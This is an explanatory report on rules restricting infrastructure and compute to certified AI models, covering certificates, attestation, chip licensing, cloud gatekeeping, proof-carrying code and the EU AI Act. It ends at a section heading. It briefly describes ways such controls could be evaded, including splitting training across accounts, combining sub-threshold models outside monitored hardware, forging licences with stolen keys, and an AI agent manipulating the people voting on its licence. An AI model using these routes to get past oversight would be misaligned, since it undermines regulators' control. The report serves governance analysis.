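# Restricting Critical Infrastructure and Computing Power to Certified AI Models: Enforcement, Standards, Costs and Competition

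## What a certified-model rule is

A certified-model rule is a legal requirement that only AI models with a valid certificate, or systems built on them, may use a given resource, such as a power grid, a payment network or a large data centre. Older industries have long had similar rules. An aircraft needs a certificate of airworthiness before it carries passengers, and a medicine needs approval before pharmacies can sell it. No government appears to have adopted a general rule of this kind for AI as of early December 2026, though several have adopted parts of one.

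A power utility might want an AI model to advise its control room. The model would read alarms, maintenance requests and operating procedures and suggest what to do, but human operators would still make the decisions. This is close to existing practice. California ISO, which runs most of California's grid, describes in its *2025 Year in Review* a pilot that used large language models (the kind behind ChatGPT) to help manage planned maintenance. The supplier, Open Access Technology International (OATI), has since put the system into production. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that it goes through more than 500 outage requests in under eight minutes each night, before human reviewers start work, and that the reviewers keep final authority. Khuhro is an OATI executive, so these are a vendor's figures about its own product. An earlier US national laboratory report,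 *eGridGPT* (2024), outlined a more ambitious assistant that would test actions on a simulated copy of the grid before recommending them to operators.

North American grid security standards neither forbid nor authorize any of this. Nearly all of them predate generative AI and do not mention it, as a post on the industry site Energy Central points out. Suppose a legislature then allows only certified models in control rooms.

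### The five parts

Any such rule has a resource, a gatekeeper, a certificate, a certifier and a sanction. The resource is whatever the rule protects, in this case the control room and the equipment it directs. The gatekeeper is the party or device that checks the certificate and grants or refuses access. The utility could do this, but it would then be policing a purchase it wants to make. The gatekeeper could instead be the cloud company that hosts the model or, in more ambitious proposals, the chip that runs it. The certifier examines the model and issues the certificate. It might be a public agency, a private laboratory or, in the weakest arrangement, the developer. The sanction is the penalty for breaking the rule, which could range from a fine to disconnection.

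The certificate needs the most design work. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026), a detailed single-author blueprint, proposes a digitally signed file that a regulator, an insurer or an infrastructure operator could query. The file would state what the system may do and where, which version of the policy the certifier applied, any conditions (such as a mandatory human veto) and an expiry date. It would also show whether the certifier had revoked the certificate, or withdrawn it early, after an incident or a change in the model. Revocation works only if gatekeepers learn of it. A utility that checked the file only on the day of installation would keep running a model that lost its certificate a month later.

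Someone also has to set the pass mark. Saparning would score each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk ($R$), alignment with intended goals and professional norms ($A$), effects on third parties ($E$), human control ($C$) and auditability ($T$), and would approve it only if every score reaches its own threshold:

$$x_i \ge \tau_i \quad \text{for every } i \in \{R, A, E, C, T\}$$

The thresholds $\tau_i$ depend on the jurisdiction and the field of use. For critical infrastructure, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also clear the threshold, so a model that scores well on little evidence would fail. Because every score must pass, excellent auditability cannot make up for a shutdown switch that does not work. Saparning defines risk as the expected probability and severity of harm, but the inequality makes sense only if a high risk score means little risk.

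It is harder to decide where the thresholds should come from. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that no major regulatory framework quantifies acceptable risk. In the procedure it proposes, an authority first sets an acceptable failure probability $\delta$ and a range of disturbances $\varepsilon$ that the system must withstand. The developer then uses statistical testing to show that the system stays within those limits. The paper applies this procedure to an automatic emergency braking system and obtains a certificate with a stated scope and a trigger for re-certification. Braking is an easy case because a car that fails to stop has clearly failed. Failure is much harder to define when the output is advice that an operator may ignore. The utility's adviser would probably run on a general-purpose model, and the paper leaves the governance of such models as an open problem.

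### What the certificate attaches to

Saparning describes a deployment as a bundle, $S = (M, D, A, H, C, U)$, of the model, its data, the actions it can take, the human oversight, the technical controls and the intended use. ($A$ and $C$ have different meanings here than in the scores above.) The bundle helps show what different kinds of certificate would miss.

A certificate on the model's weights, the trained numbers that determine its behaviour, fixes only $M$. The same weights can be used to summarise procedures in one control room and to open circuit breakers in another. The certificate also covers only the exact weights that were certified. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that OATI set out to train its underlying models on California ISO's own outage history, internal dictionaries and operating procedures. If that training changed the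 weights, a certificate for the original model would no longer cover the model in use.

Saparning argues for certifying the complete system in a stated use, which closes this gap. This approach requires many assessments, because each utility needs its own certificate and a new data feed or model update may call for a fresh assessment. Advice from grid specialists on the panel that Khuhro describes suggests that this burden is real. They recommended validating AI tools separately for each use and each grid area, because results from one may not carry over to another.

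A regulator could instead certify the developer as a firm with sound testing and security. This would require far fewer certificates, but a careful firm can still release a bad model. The developer's certificate also offers little assurance about a model that a third party modifies after release, since the certified firm never examined the version in use. A certificate for the operator, such as a utility, would establish that its staff know how to supervise an AI adviser and when to override it, but would do little about a model defect that competent staff cannot see. A legislature could require several of these certificates together, which would add to the costs.

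### How a gatekeeper recognises a model

A trained model is stored as a set of files full of numbers. A model hash is a short number that a standard formula computes from those files. Changing any digit in the files changes the hash, and it is practically impossible to construct a different set of files with the same hash. The certifier signs the certificate with a secret key, and this digital signature ties the hash to the certifier. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm who signed the certificate and that nobody has changed it since.

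With these two tools the utility can compare the files on its own disk with those the certifier examined, but it cannot tell which files a distant server is running. For that it needs remote attestation, a signed report from the server's hardware stating which software is on the server. The architecture in *RFC 9334* divides the work among three roles. The attester, here the server, produces evidence about its own state. The verifier checks that evidence against a policy. The relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the server. One of the document's examples is a bank system that refuses to transact with another system not known to be in a good state. A grid control system could act as the gatekeeper by refusing a model server on the same grounds.

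A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to stop a machine's owner from forging the machine's reports about itself. It is a protected area of a processor that shields code and data even from the person running the machine. The manufacturer builds secret keys into the chip, and the chip signs its reports with them, so in principle a forger would have to extract a key from the silicon. These signed reports, called attestations, establish which model is running but not whether it was tested well.

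Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A utility using one can compute the hash itself, whereas with a closed model the developer keeps the files, and the utility sends its questions over a network and has to rely on attestation from someone else's servers. The utility can also alter an open-weight model's files, and no supplier can cut off its access. Utilities still have a good reason to choose these models, because they can run them on their own premises where no outside connection is acceptable, a use Khuhro mentions. The best open-weight models also lagged the best closed ones by only about four months as of June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

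### Allowlists and blocklists

A certified-model rule is an allowlist, which permits only the models on it. A blocklist, such as the US ban on the Chinese company DeepSeek's products in civilian federal agencies, permits everything it doesn't include. Zhang (2026) reported on that ban for a Chinese state newspaper in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*.

An allowlist keeps unknown models out, while a blocklist lets them in. If someone tampers with a certified model, its hash changes and no longer matches a certificate, so an allowlist rejects it. But changing a single parameter of a banned model also gives it a new hash, which gets it past a blocklist of hashes. Blocklists therefore tend to name companies or countries, and officials then have to decide whether an American firm's modified version of a Chinese model still counts as Chinese. Blocklists are cheaper,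 because nobody needs to test the thousands of models that are not on them, whereas an allowlist shuts out every good model still awaiting certification.

### Infrastructure or computing power

The utility's rule protects infrastructure by limiting what an uncertified model can affect through the control room, but the model can still run anywhere else. A rule on computing power ("compute") applies at an earlier stage and is enforced by a compute provider, usually a cloud company. It prohibits uncertified models from running on the provider's machines at all, or prohibits developers from training them there.

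Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* why a government might want the upstream version. A model can cause some harms without access to a control room, such as by helping to design a pathogen or writing malicious code that spreads across the internet. An uncertified model on a rented server could attack the grid from outside even if every model in the control room were certified.

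When a compute rule covers training, the model cannot be certified beforehand, because there are no finished weights to hash and no system to test. The certificate would have to attach to the developer or to a training plan, which would make the rule closer to a building permit than to a certificate of airworthiness.

Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make compute attractive to regulators. It is detectable because large-scale AI work takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of power. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, as a last resort by unplugging it, whereas a published algorithm or a leaked set of weights can spread at almost no cost. It is quantifiable because officials can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, a handful of companies control its supply. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence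 infrastructure* uses estimates from 2024 and 2025 to put Nvidia's share of the market for AI graphics processors at more than 80%, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of contracts for the most advanced chips at about 90%. A single Dutch firm, ASML, supplies the lithography machines needed to make the latest generations of chips.

Ownership of the finished chips is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* notes that even leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest, so a few cloud companies could in principle refuse to run even the best-known models.

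These are properties of hardware, but a certified-model rule has to identify models. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties but rate trained models low on detectability and quantifiability. They also note that finding a data centre does not reveal which models are running inside it, and that single copies of a model need so little compute that regulators would struggle to find them. Inexpensive modifications after training can also make a model less safe. A government can therefore restrict access to compute without knowing which models run on it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that existing rules have not filled this gap, since the EU, US and UK approaches all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying model properties and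 computing workloads among its unsolved problems, and calls many of the tools it surveys "hypothetical and speculative".

### Existing rules and the evidence available

The nearest existing rules each have only some of the five parts. The DeepSeek ban has a resource (the agencies' systems) and gatekeepers (the agencies), but no certifier. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes a US rule of November 2026 that requires overseas data centres to identify their end users if they serve companies in China and certain other countries. Access under that rule depends almost entirely on the customer rather than the model. The California, New York and Illinois laws are based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and have no gatekeepers. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill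 Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* covers a bill that would let the US Department of Homeland Security order dangerous systems to shut down, which is a sanction without a certificate. The EU AI Act has conformity assessments, which establish whether a product meets set requirements, but Saparning objects that they do not produce a machine-readable permission that a gatekeeper could check.

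No complete certified-model rule exists to observe, so the evidence for judging the idea is indirect. Theory can show when a gatekeeper would gain by cheating and how likely detection must be to prevent it, under assumptions that may not hold. Legal texts show what a certificate would attest, and technical specifications show how a machine could read it, but neither proves that anything works in practice. Engineering studies come closer because they measure how the checks perform and how attackers get round them. Other fields that require products to be certified before use have long track records, though mostly with products that change more slowly than AI models. Recent restrictions show what governments have been willing to impose, usually on named companies or countries. Cost estimates are largely forecasts. Market studies can measure how concentrated neighbouring markets already are,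 but the effect of a certificate has to be inferred from that.

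## Theory: where a rule could be enforced and when it deters

A certified-model rule could be enforced at three points: the infrastructure operator, the compute provider or the chip. A power utility knows what it uses a model for but doesn't control models running elsewhere. A cloud company knows who its customers are and how much computing power they buy, but usually not which models they run. A chip processes every number in a computation but contains no information about how people will use the result.

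### The infrastructure operator

The simplest rule makes the operator responsible. A utility would check a model's certificate before connecting it to the control room, keep a record, and check again whenever the model changed. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how governments already use airlines this way, requiring them to verify passengers' identities, keep records and deny boarding in specified cases. A utility would have more to gain from breaking the rule, though, because skipping certification would save its full cost, while an airline that boards the wrong passenger gains only one fare.

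An operator, such as a utility, has one advantage over any gatekeeper further upstream, because it knows what its own model is for. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enforcing rules inside the chip, but concedes that a chip cannot tell whether someone searching software for vulnerabilities means to repair or exploit them. If the certificate covers a system in a stated use, as Saparning proposes, the operator is the only gatekeeper well placed to confirm that the actual use matches.

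### When a fine deters

Because the operator polices itself, the rule depends on what happens to operators that cheat. Let $s$ be the money an operator saves by evading the rule, $p$ the probability that the regulator detects it, $F$ the fine, and $L$ the value of the access it loses if caught. An operator that cares only about expected cost will comply when

$$s < p\,(F + L)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that evasion saves an operator 400,000 euros, and that an operator caught evading pays the maximum fine of 15 million euros but keeps its access. Complying is then cheaper if the probability of detection is above 400,000 / 15,000,000, so catching about 2.7% of evaders would be enough to deter evasion. If the regulator usually imposed only a tenth of the maximum fine, it would have to catch about 27%.

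Small firms, however, may have no reason to comply if the law caps their fines to protect them from ruin. Suppose the cap is 3% of turnover. A firm with a turnover of 10 million euros then pays at most 300,000 euros. Evasion still saves it 400,000 euros, so it profits even if detection is certain.

The threat of losing access can restore deterrence. If detection is certain, the firm complies when access is worth more than 100,000 euros to it. If the chance of detection is 10%, access must be worth more than 3.7 million euros, over a third of the firm's annual turnover. Access could plausibly be worth that much to a company whose whole business depends on the restricted resource, but this is much less likely for one that uses an AI model to save a few hours of paperwork.

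In practice, deterrence depends on operators' own estimate of the probability $p$. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, describe how US banks responded to the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act. From 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce the duties, and few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reporting then rose sharply. The sum was small for a large bank, so the most likely explanation is that other banks raised their estimate of $p$. Congress later tried to raise $p$ further by increasing the rewards for whistleblowers, and a certified-model rule could offer similar rewards at little cost.

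### The compute provider

If the operator rents its computing power, the provider can withdraw access. Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers can secure models against theft, keep records of who used how much compute, verify what customers tell regulators, and enforce AI rules by cutting customers off. Two of their examples amount to a certified-model rule, under which a provider checks whether a deployed model has an adequate licence or certificate and refuses to deploy one that lacks it. They regard providers as efficient gatekeepers partly because each typically serves several AI firms.

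Providers already hold much of the information they would need. They bill by the chip-hour, which gives them a good estimate of how many calculations a customer has run. They can probably also tell whether a customer is training a large model or using a finished one at large scale. If a developer claimed to have trained several small models, each too small to fall under a reporting rule, the provider could check whether its records fit that claim or suggest a single large training run.

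None of these records identifies the model, however. Heim and colleagues judge that providers can readily close an account but cannot yet block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Customers have good commercial reasons to refuse that access, and some providers sell "confidential" services designed to prevent it. Heim and colleagues hope the technology behind these services can also help regulators by letting customers prove facts about a workload without revealing the rest. Under a certified-model rule, customers would use remote attestation to prove the hash of the model they are running.

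Until that works at scale, providers can more easily enforce rules about customers, such as the US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips. Egan and Heim propose identity checks modelled on the "know your customer" checks in banking. Before selling a company large amounts of compute, a provider would establish who owns and controls it and record the stated purpose. The provider would then watch for use that did not fit that purpose and report high-risk customers to the government. The same check could confirm that the customer followed required safety practices. Egan and Heim favour checking at this point mainly because a provider can shut off rented access at any time, whereas a government cannot recall a chip it has allowed abroad.

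When banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, people avoided the reports by splitting larger sums across days and accounts. A developer could likewise get around such checks by spreading a training run over several accounts or providers. To spot this, the providers would have to share information about their customers, which US antitrust law may restrict.

The threshold is a bigger problem for a certified-model rule. Egan and Heim would start the checks at roughly the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, so that the checks fall only on the largest developers, and they largely leave aside the everyday use of finished models. Running an uncertified model to advise a water company would take a tiny fraction of that compute. A threshold low enough to catch it would also cover a vast number of ordinary customers.

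The deterrence condition also applies to the provider. If a customer without a certificate would bring a cloud company 20 million euros in profit, a 15 million euro fine would not make the company turn that customer away, even if detection were certain. The penalty has to grow with the profit from customers the provider should refuse, or put something larger at risk, such as its right to sell to the government. Heim and colleagues would extend the same duties to technology companies that run AI in their own data centres, so that no company could escape by calling its use internal, but those companies would be policing themselves, as the utility does.

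### The expiring chip licence

A rule built into the chip relies less on the honesty of whoever owns it. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, sets out a minimal design for offline licensing, in which an AI chip stops working unless its owner keeps supplying it with licences from a regulator. Each licence is a small signed file. It names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a fixed number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. Petrie's example grants $10^{15}$ cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.5 to 2 billion cycles per second. The procedure has four steps:

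1. When the chip starts up or exhausts its allowance, it looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key, which the manufacturer has stored in the firmware (the chip's built-in software).
3. If the licence passes, the chip permanently records the serial number and adds the new cycles to a meter. Otherwise it refuses to compute and requests a licence.
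4. The meter counts down while the chip works. At zero the chip halts and goes back to step 1.

The chip's identity number prevents an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, the serial number prevents reuse, and the signature prevents forgery. An owner might try to load old firmware that lacks the licence check, so the chip also needs a counter that only moves forward, which lets it reject earlier versions. Petrie infers from public documentation that Nvidia's H100 chip already has such a counter.

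Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent, since it requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) cite it in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* and add that an expired licence could slow a chip down instead of stopping it. A slowdown would suit critical infrastructure better, because a clerical delay at the regulator should not shut down a control room.

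Offline licensing can cover the machines that utilities, hospitals and armed forces deliberately keep off the internet. A common objection is that such machines cannot contact a licensing server, but they don't need to, because the chip can check the signature itself. The owner collects the chips' identity numbers and sends them to the regulator (Petrie suggests email), and someone carries the licence files to the isolated machines.

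The drawback is slower revocation. The regulator withdraws permission by declining to issue the next licence, so a site with six months of licences in hand can keep operating for six months. Petrie would make owners prove that they had used their old licences before they received more, which limits stockpiling but does not shorten the licences. A chip's memory limits how short licences can be. Petrie estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of permanent memory in which to record used licences. If each licence takes up one bit, 100 bits would allow a new licence every 18 days over a five-year life, and 20 bits one every three months.

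Offline licensing also authorises chips rather than models, as a certified-model rule would need to, so a licensed chip can run any model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests a partial remedy in which the regulator renews a licence only after auditors have seen evidence of what the chip has been running. An uncertified model could then run until the current licence expired, but not much longer.

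### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

Petrie and colleagues propose hardware that checks work before it runs. Their design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), puts the AI chip and a second, simpler "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure. In the version that Petrie and Aarne develop furthest, all data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor on their way to the AI chip. It compares them with a stored set of rules and can block whatever breaks those rules. If someone breaks into the enclosure, sensors trigger erasure of the secret keys and can also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The guarantee processor might need a firmware update every three months and would block the chip without one, so an owner could not avoid new rules by skipping updates.

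The processors can also apply a rule across thousands of chips. Each one attaches a signed receipt to the results it passes on, recording how much computation went into them, and the next processor adds its own computation to the total. The final receipt can show that training a model took less compute than the permitted limit, without disclosing the exact amount or anything else about the model. The processors could also stop a training run that was about to exceed the limit.

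For a certified-model rule, the most relevant option is a signed workload. An authority would sign a specific task as safe, such as running a given model with given safeguards, and the guarantee processor would let it run, which is close to a hardware allowlist. Petrie and colleagues intend these approvals to be irrevocable, to protect chip owners from whoever sets the rules, though they acknowledge that a model's dangers may emerge long after its approval. A certified-model rule has to allow certificates to be revoked, so it would have to give up some of this protection.

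The guarantee processor can also fail to detect that a model is part of a larger system. A developer could train several specialised models, each under the size limit, and combine them outside the monitored hardware. Petrie and colleagues expect the smaller components to limit the combined system's capability, and suggest setting the thresholds conservatively.

How secure the hardware has to be depends on who is attacking it. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish attackers who spend little and fear discovery, those who spend heavily but still want to avoid being caught, and those who spend heavily and do not care about being caught. A regulated utility would normally be in the first group, so a seal that reveals tampering may be enough, because it raises $p$ and the fine then deters the utility. A hostile government may not care about being caught or fined, so the hardware has to withstand the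 attack, and Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat today's best enclosures. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends chip licensing for a more modest purpose, to reduce the number of smuggled chips that still work while export controls remain in place.

### Who holds the signing key

With either chip design, whoever holds the signing key could disable chips across a whole economy by withholding licences, including chips that the power grid depends on. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want governments to use this power as a "pause button" for dangerous AI development. They also warn that anyone who stole the key could forge licences for any chip.

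The usual reply is to share the key. Petrie suggests that a licence could require signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. If a licence needs signatures from $k$ of $n$ keyholders, a thief must steal $k$ keys to forge one, and blocking one takes $n-k+1$ refusals. With two signatures out of three, forging takes two stolen keys and blocking takes two refusals. The two numbers add up to $n+1$, so for a given group, raising $k$ makes forgery harder but lets fewer members block a licence. Improving both requires more keyholders, who must also agree on what deserves a licence.

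Sharing the regulator's key does not protect the manufacturer's key. The chip accepts any firmware signed with that key, so a thief or corrupt employee who had it could install a version that ignores licences. Petrie recognises this risk, which is probably the more serious of the two because a single company holds the key.

Petrie and colleagues offer a different safeguard, a baseline set of rules that a chip falls back on when its licence expires, which they compare to a bill of rights. Small groups of chips would always work, as would any workload that the authorities had signed as safe. But nobody can reliably force owners to update the baseline, so a loophole could last as long as the chip. They also point out that the hardware could report on compliance without enforcing anything, which would give governments no new means of coercion but would make the rule depend on fines again.

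*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes giving the people affected by an AI agent a say in whether it gets a licence. Verified individuals contribute to a fund for the agent or a fund against it. For each side, the mechanism adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total, which favours broad support over wealth. In the paper's example, five supporters who give 4 units each produce a score of $(5 \times \sqrt{4})^2 = 100$, while a single opponent who gives 36 produces a score of 36. The agent gets its licence even though the opponent gave more than all the supporters combined. The margin determines how much compute the licence grants, up to a safety ceiling that a certifier sets and voting cannot raise.

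This spreads the power to issue licences, but the certifier still sets the ceiling. The proposal is a mathematical model, and Chandra and colleagues restrict it to agents whose effects are reversible, which would exclude much of power grid control. They say their central open problem is that the agent might manipulate the people who vote on it.

### Private and foreign hardware

Chips that people already own are a practical problem for any hardware rule. A firmware update could add Petrie's licence check to them, but the owner would have to install it. A government could make the update compulsory or a condition of buying more chips, and manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. These incentives work on a company that plans to keep buying, but not on someone who has acquired a few servers and wants nothing more from the supplier.

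A control room may need only a few servers. A utility that runs an open-weight model on its own premises has no compute provider that could cut it off. The baseline rules that protect chip owners from abuse would probably exempt its hardware too, because they don't cover small groups of chips. In many cases, the operator may therefore be the only gatekeeper for a rule that protects infrastructure, and the regulator would have to rely on inspections and fines. Chip and cloud controls are much better suited to a rule about large-scale computing power.

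A rule is even harder to enforce on foreign hardware. If only one country imposes it, developers can move their work to a provider elsewhere, which is why Heim and colleagues say their scheme depends on several countries adopting it. Even if the major powers agreed to use flexHEG chips, any state able to make its own chips could leave the agreement by producing them without the second processor.

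Petrie and colleagues report a simple game-theoretic model in which such an agreement is stable if a state that breaks it has at most a 75% chance of winning the resulting race, the race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning is worth no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. If keeping the agreement is worth 1 and losing and catastrophe are both worth 0, breaking it at these limits is worth about $0.9 \times 0.75 \times 1.5 \approx 1.01$. A government slightly more confident of winning, or slightly less worried about catastrophe, would therefore do better to break it.

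### Code that carries a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose a much stricter rule in *Provably Safe Systems*. Powerful hardware would run only proof-carrying code, software that comes with a formal mathematical proof that it meets a stated specification. The hardware would check the proof before running the code. The proof would replace the certificate, and a small proof-checking program would perform most of the certifier's tasks.

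Tegmark and Omohundro assume that the adversary may be smarter than any human. Safety training makes harmful behaviour rarer without eliminating it, and a model that passes its tests may still have faults the testers missed. A sufficiently capable AI, or a malicious person using one, may well find those faults. Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that, because a computer has a finite number of states, if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it. If a correct proof does exist, no system can do what it rules out, however intelligent the system is. They conclude that proof is probably the only guaranteed way to keep control of very powerful AI.

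Proofs are much easier to check than to find, which makes the proposal more practical than it sounds. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for one large library of formal mathematics that is only 300 lines of code. An untrusted AI could therefore write both the program and the proof, as long as it did not write the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to drug approval, where a company has to satisfy government experts before it sells a medicine, except that the hardware would enforce the decision automatically.

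The logical step is sound for a finite machine with an exact description, but the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find. The proof also covers only the description, so it may not hold if an attacker tampers with the physical chip. Tegmark and Omohundro list tamper detection among the unsolved problems. They also note that hardware that destroys itself when attacked is easy for an attacker to disable, a serious drawback in a power station.

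Someone also has to write the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to do this with help from AI. They consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials, and they leave harder requirements, such as not driving humanity extinct, for later. The requirements for a grid adviser would fall somewhere in between. Given an accurate model of the grid, engineers could specify that no recommended switching sequence may overload a line, but they could not write a comparable formula for sound advice during a storm. Whoever wrote the specification would also decide what every chip could run, so the worry about the signing key would apply to the specification too.

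Neural networks are the largest obstacle to applying the rule to today's AI models. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful proof-carrying programs will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. They would use neural networks to discover useful methods, then use other AI tools to extract those methods and rewrite them as ordinary code. They expect no loss of performance, because they attribute the success of neural networks to how well they learn, not to how they run once trained. If they are wrong, or if the extraction fails, the rule would ban almost every model that people now want to certify.

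A weaker version of the idea avoids this by verifying each action instead of the model. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that even an inscrutable model could be required to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. For example, a language model could propose a switching sequence with a proof that it keeps every line within its limits, and the control system would check the proof before acting. The guarantee would cover only the properties that engineers had managed to specify, but for physical equipment those include some of the most important ones.

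In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro could point only to systems that proved theorems people had already proved, and they called writing verified code and proving it correct the two really hard steps. AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs of major open problems. This progress makes both steps look far more achievable and strengthens the case for requiring proofs of individual actions or of conventional control software. But better provers do not supply a specification or ensure that the formal model of the grid matches the real one, and they cannot prove that a language model never gives dangerous advice if it sometimes does.

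## Laws and standards: what a certificate would attest

A formal proof would settle whether a system can break a stated rule. Existing law requires much less of an AI developer, mainly tests, documents and a signature. How much a gatekeeper could learn from a certificate therefore depends on who signs it and what that person has examined. The EU AI Act, for example, names infrastructure uses and sets out a procedure for assessing them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows the resulting text.

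### Which infrastructure uses the EU AI Act covers

The Act's heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and its second point covers systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Payment networks are not on that list. A large data centre may count as critical digital infrastructure, but the point then applies to AI that helps run the site safely, not to the models customers train or run there. The Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, but it does not make access to computing power depend on a certificate, so it resembles only the infrastructure version of a certified-model rule.

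A lot depends on the term "safety component". A component qualifies if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. The July amendment excluded systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Lawyers could argue either side about an assistant that sorts a grid operator's maintenance requests. Its purpose is to save staff time, which looks like service efficiency, but if it overlooks that two planned outages would together overload a third line, a hospital could lose power. The maker judges first whether the assistant qualifies.

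Article 6(3) gives the maker a second way to avoid the high-risk category. Even a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because the system performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares the ground for an assessment. A maker that relies on this exception must write down its reasoning, register the system and show the reasoning to the authorities if they ask. The European Commission was due to publish guidelines on these distinctions by 2 February 2026, but in June Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) was still describing a draft.

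None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, including infrastructure. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028.

The Act will cover a system that was on the market before the deadline only if its design later changes significantly. According to one of the amendment's recitals, the explanatory notes that open an EU law, a single sale before the deadline exempts every later unit of the same type and model. A supplier that sells one grid-protection system in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design for years without any conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, a requirement that might apply to a city's water department but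 not to a private utility.

### What the maker has to show, and to whom

The Act places most duties on the "provider", the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. For high-risk systems, Articles 9 to 15 require the provider to meet requirements on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Some of these requirements are concrete. For instance, the system must be able to record events automatically, and the people overseeing it must be able to override its output or stop it in a safe state.

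The pass mark is much vaguer. The provider must reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable" and test the system against metrics and probability thresholds fixed in advance. The Act gives no figure for the acceptable risk or the thresholds, a gap that *Bounding the Black Box* identified in major regulatory frameworks generally. Two suppliers of similar grid software could choose failure thresholds that differ tenfold and both declare conformity, if each could justify its choice as appropriate to the intended purpose.

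The provider also assesses itself, because Article 43(2) assigns infrastructure systems to a procedure called internal control, which involves no outside body. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines its technical documentation and confirms that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system match that documentation. Finally, it signs a declaration of conformity on its sole responsibility and applies the CE mark, the EU's general sign that a product meets its rules. A utility that demanded proof of compliance in December 2027 would therefore receive a statement from the seller. The authorities can ask for the evidence behind that statement, but nobody outside the company has to examine the system before the utility switches it on.

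The Act requires an outside check for some other systems. A company selling facial recognition must go to a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a national authority, unless the company has fully applied the relevant standards. The notified body reviews the company's quality management and technical documentation. It can obtain the training and test data, demand more tests and, if still not satisfied, run its own. It may inspect the model's parameters only when all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. Its certificate identifies the system, states any conditions and lasts at most four years for an Annex III use.

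Such a certificate comes much closer to what a certified-model rule needs, although its revocation procedure is weak. A notified body that withdraws a certificate must tell its national authority and the other notified bodies, but the provider is responsible for warning customers. A utility might therefore learn of a revocation only from the company that lost the certificate.

The Commission could extend outside assessment to infrastructure without a new law. Article 43(6) lets it do so by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. The Commission would have to consider how well self-assessment protects people and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Capacity would be a real obstacle, because biometrics is the only Annex III use among the categories in which assessors can gain approval under the July amendment.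 The Commission would have to add a category for infrastructure and then wait for assessors to qualify.

Article 46 also lets a national authority approve a particular system before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting key industrial and infrastructural assets, but the authority must still conclude that the system meets the requirements. A certified-model rule would probably need a similar exception, since a utility under attack may need a defensive tool before a certifier can examine it.

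### A system in a stated use

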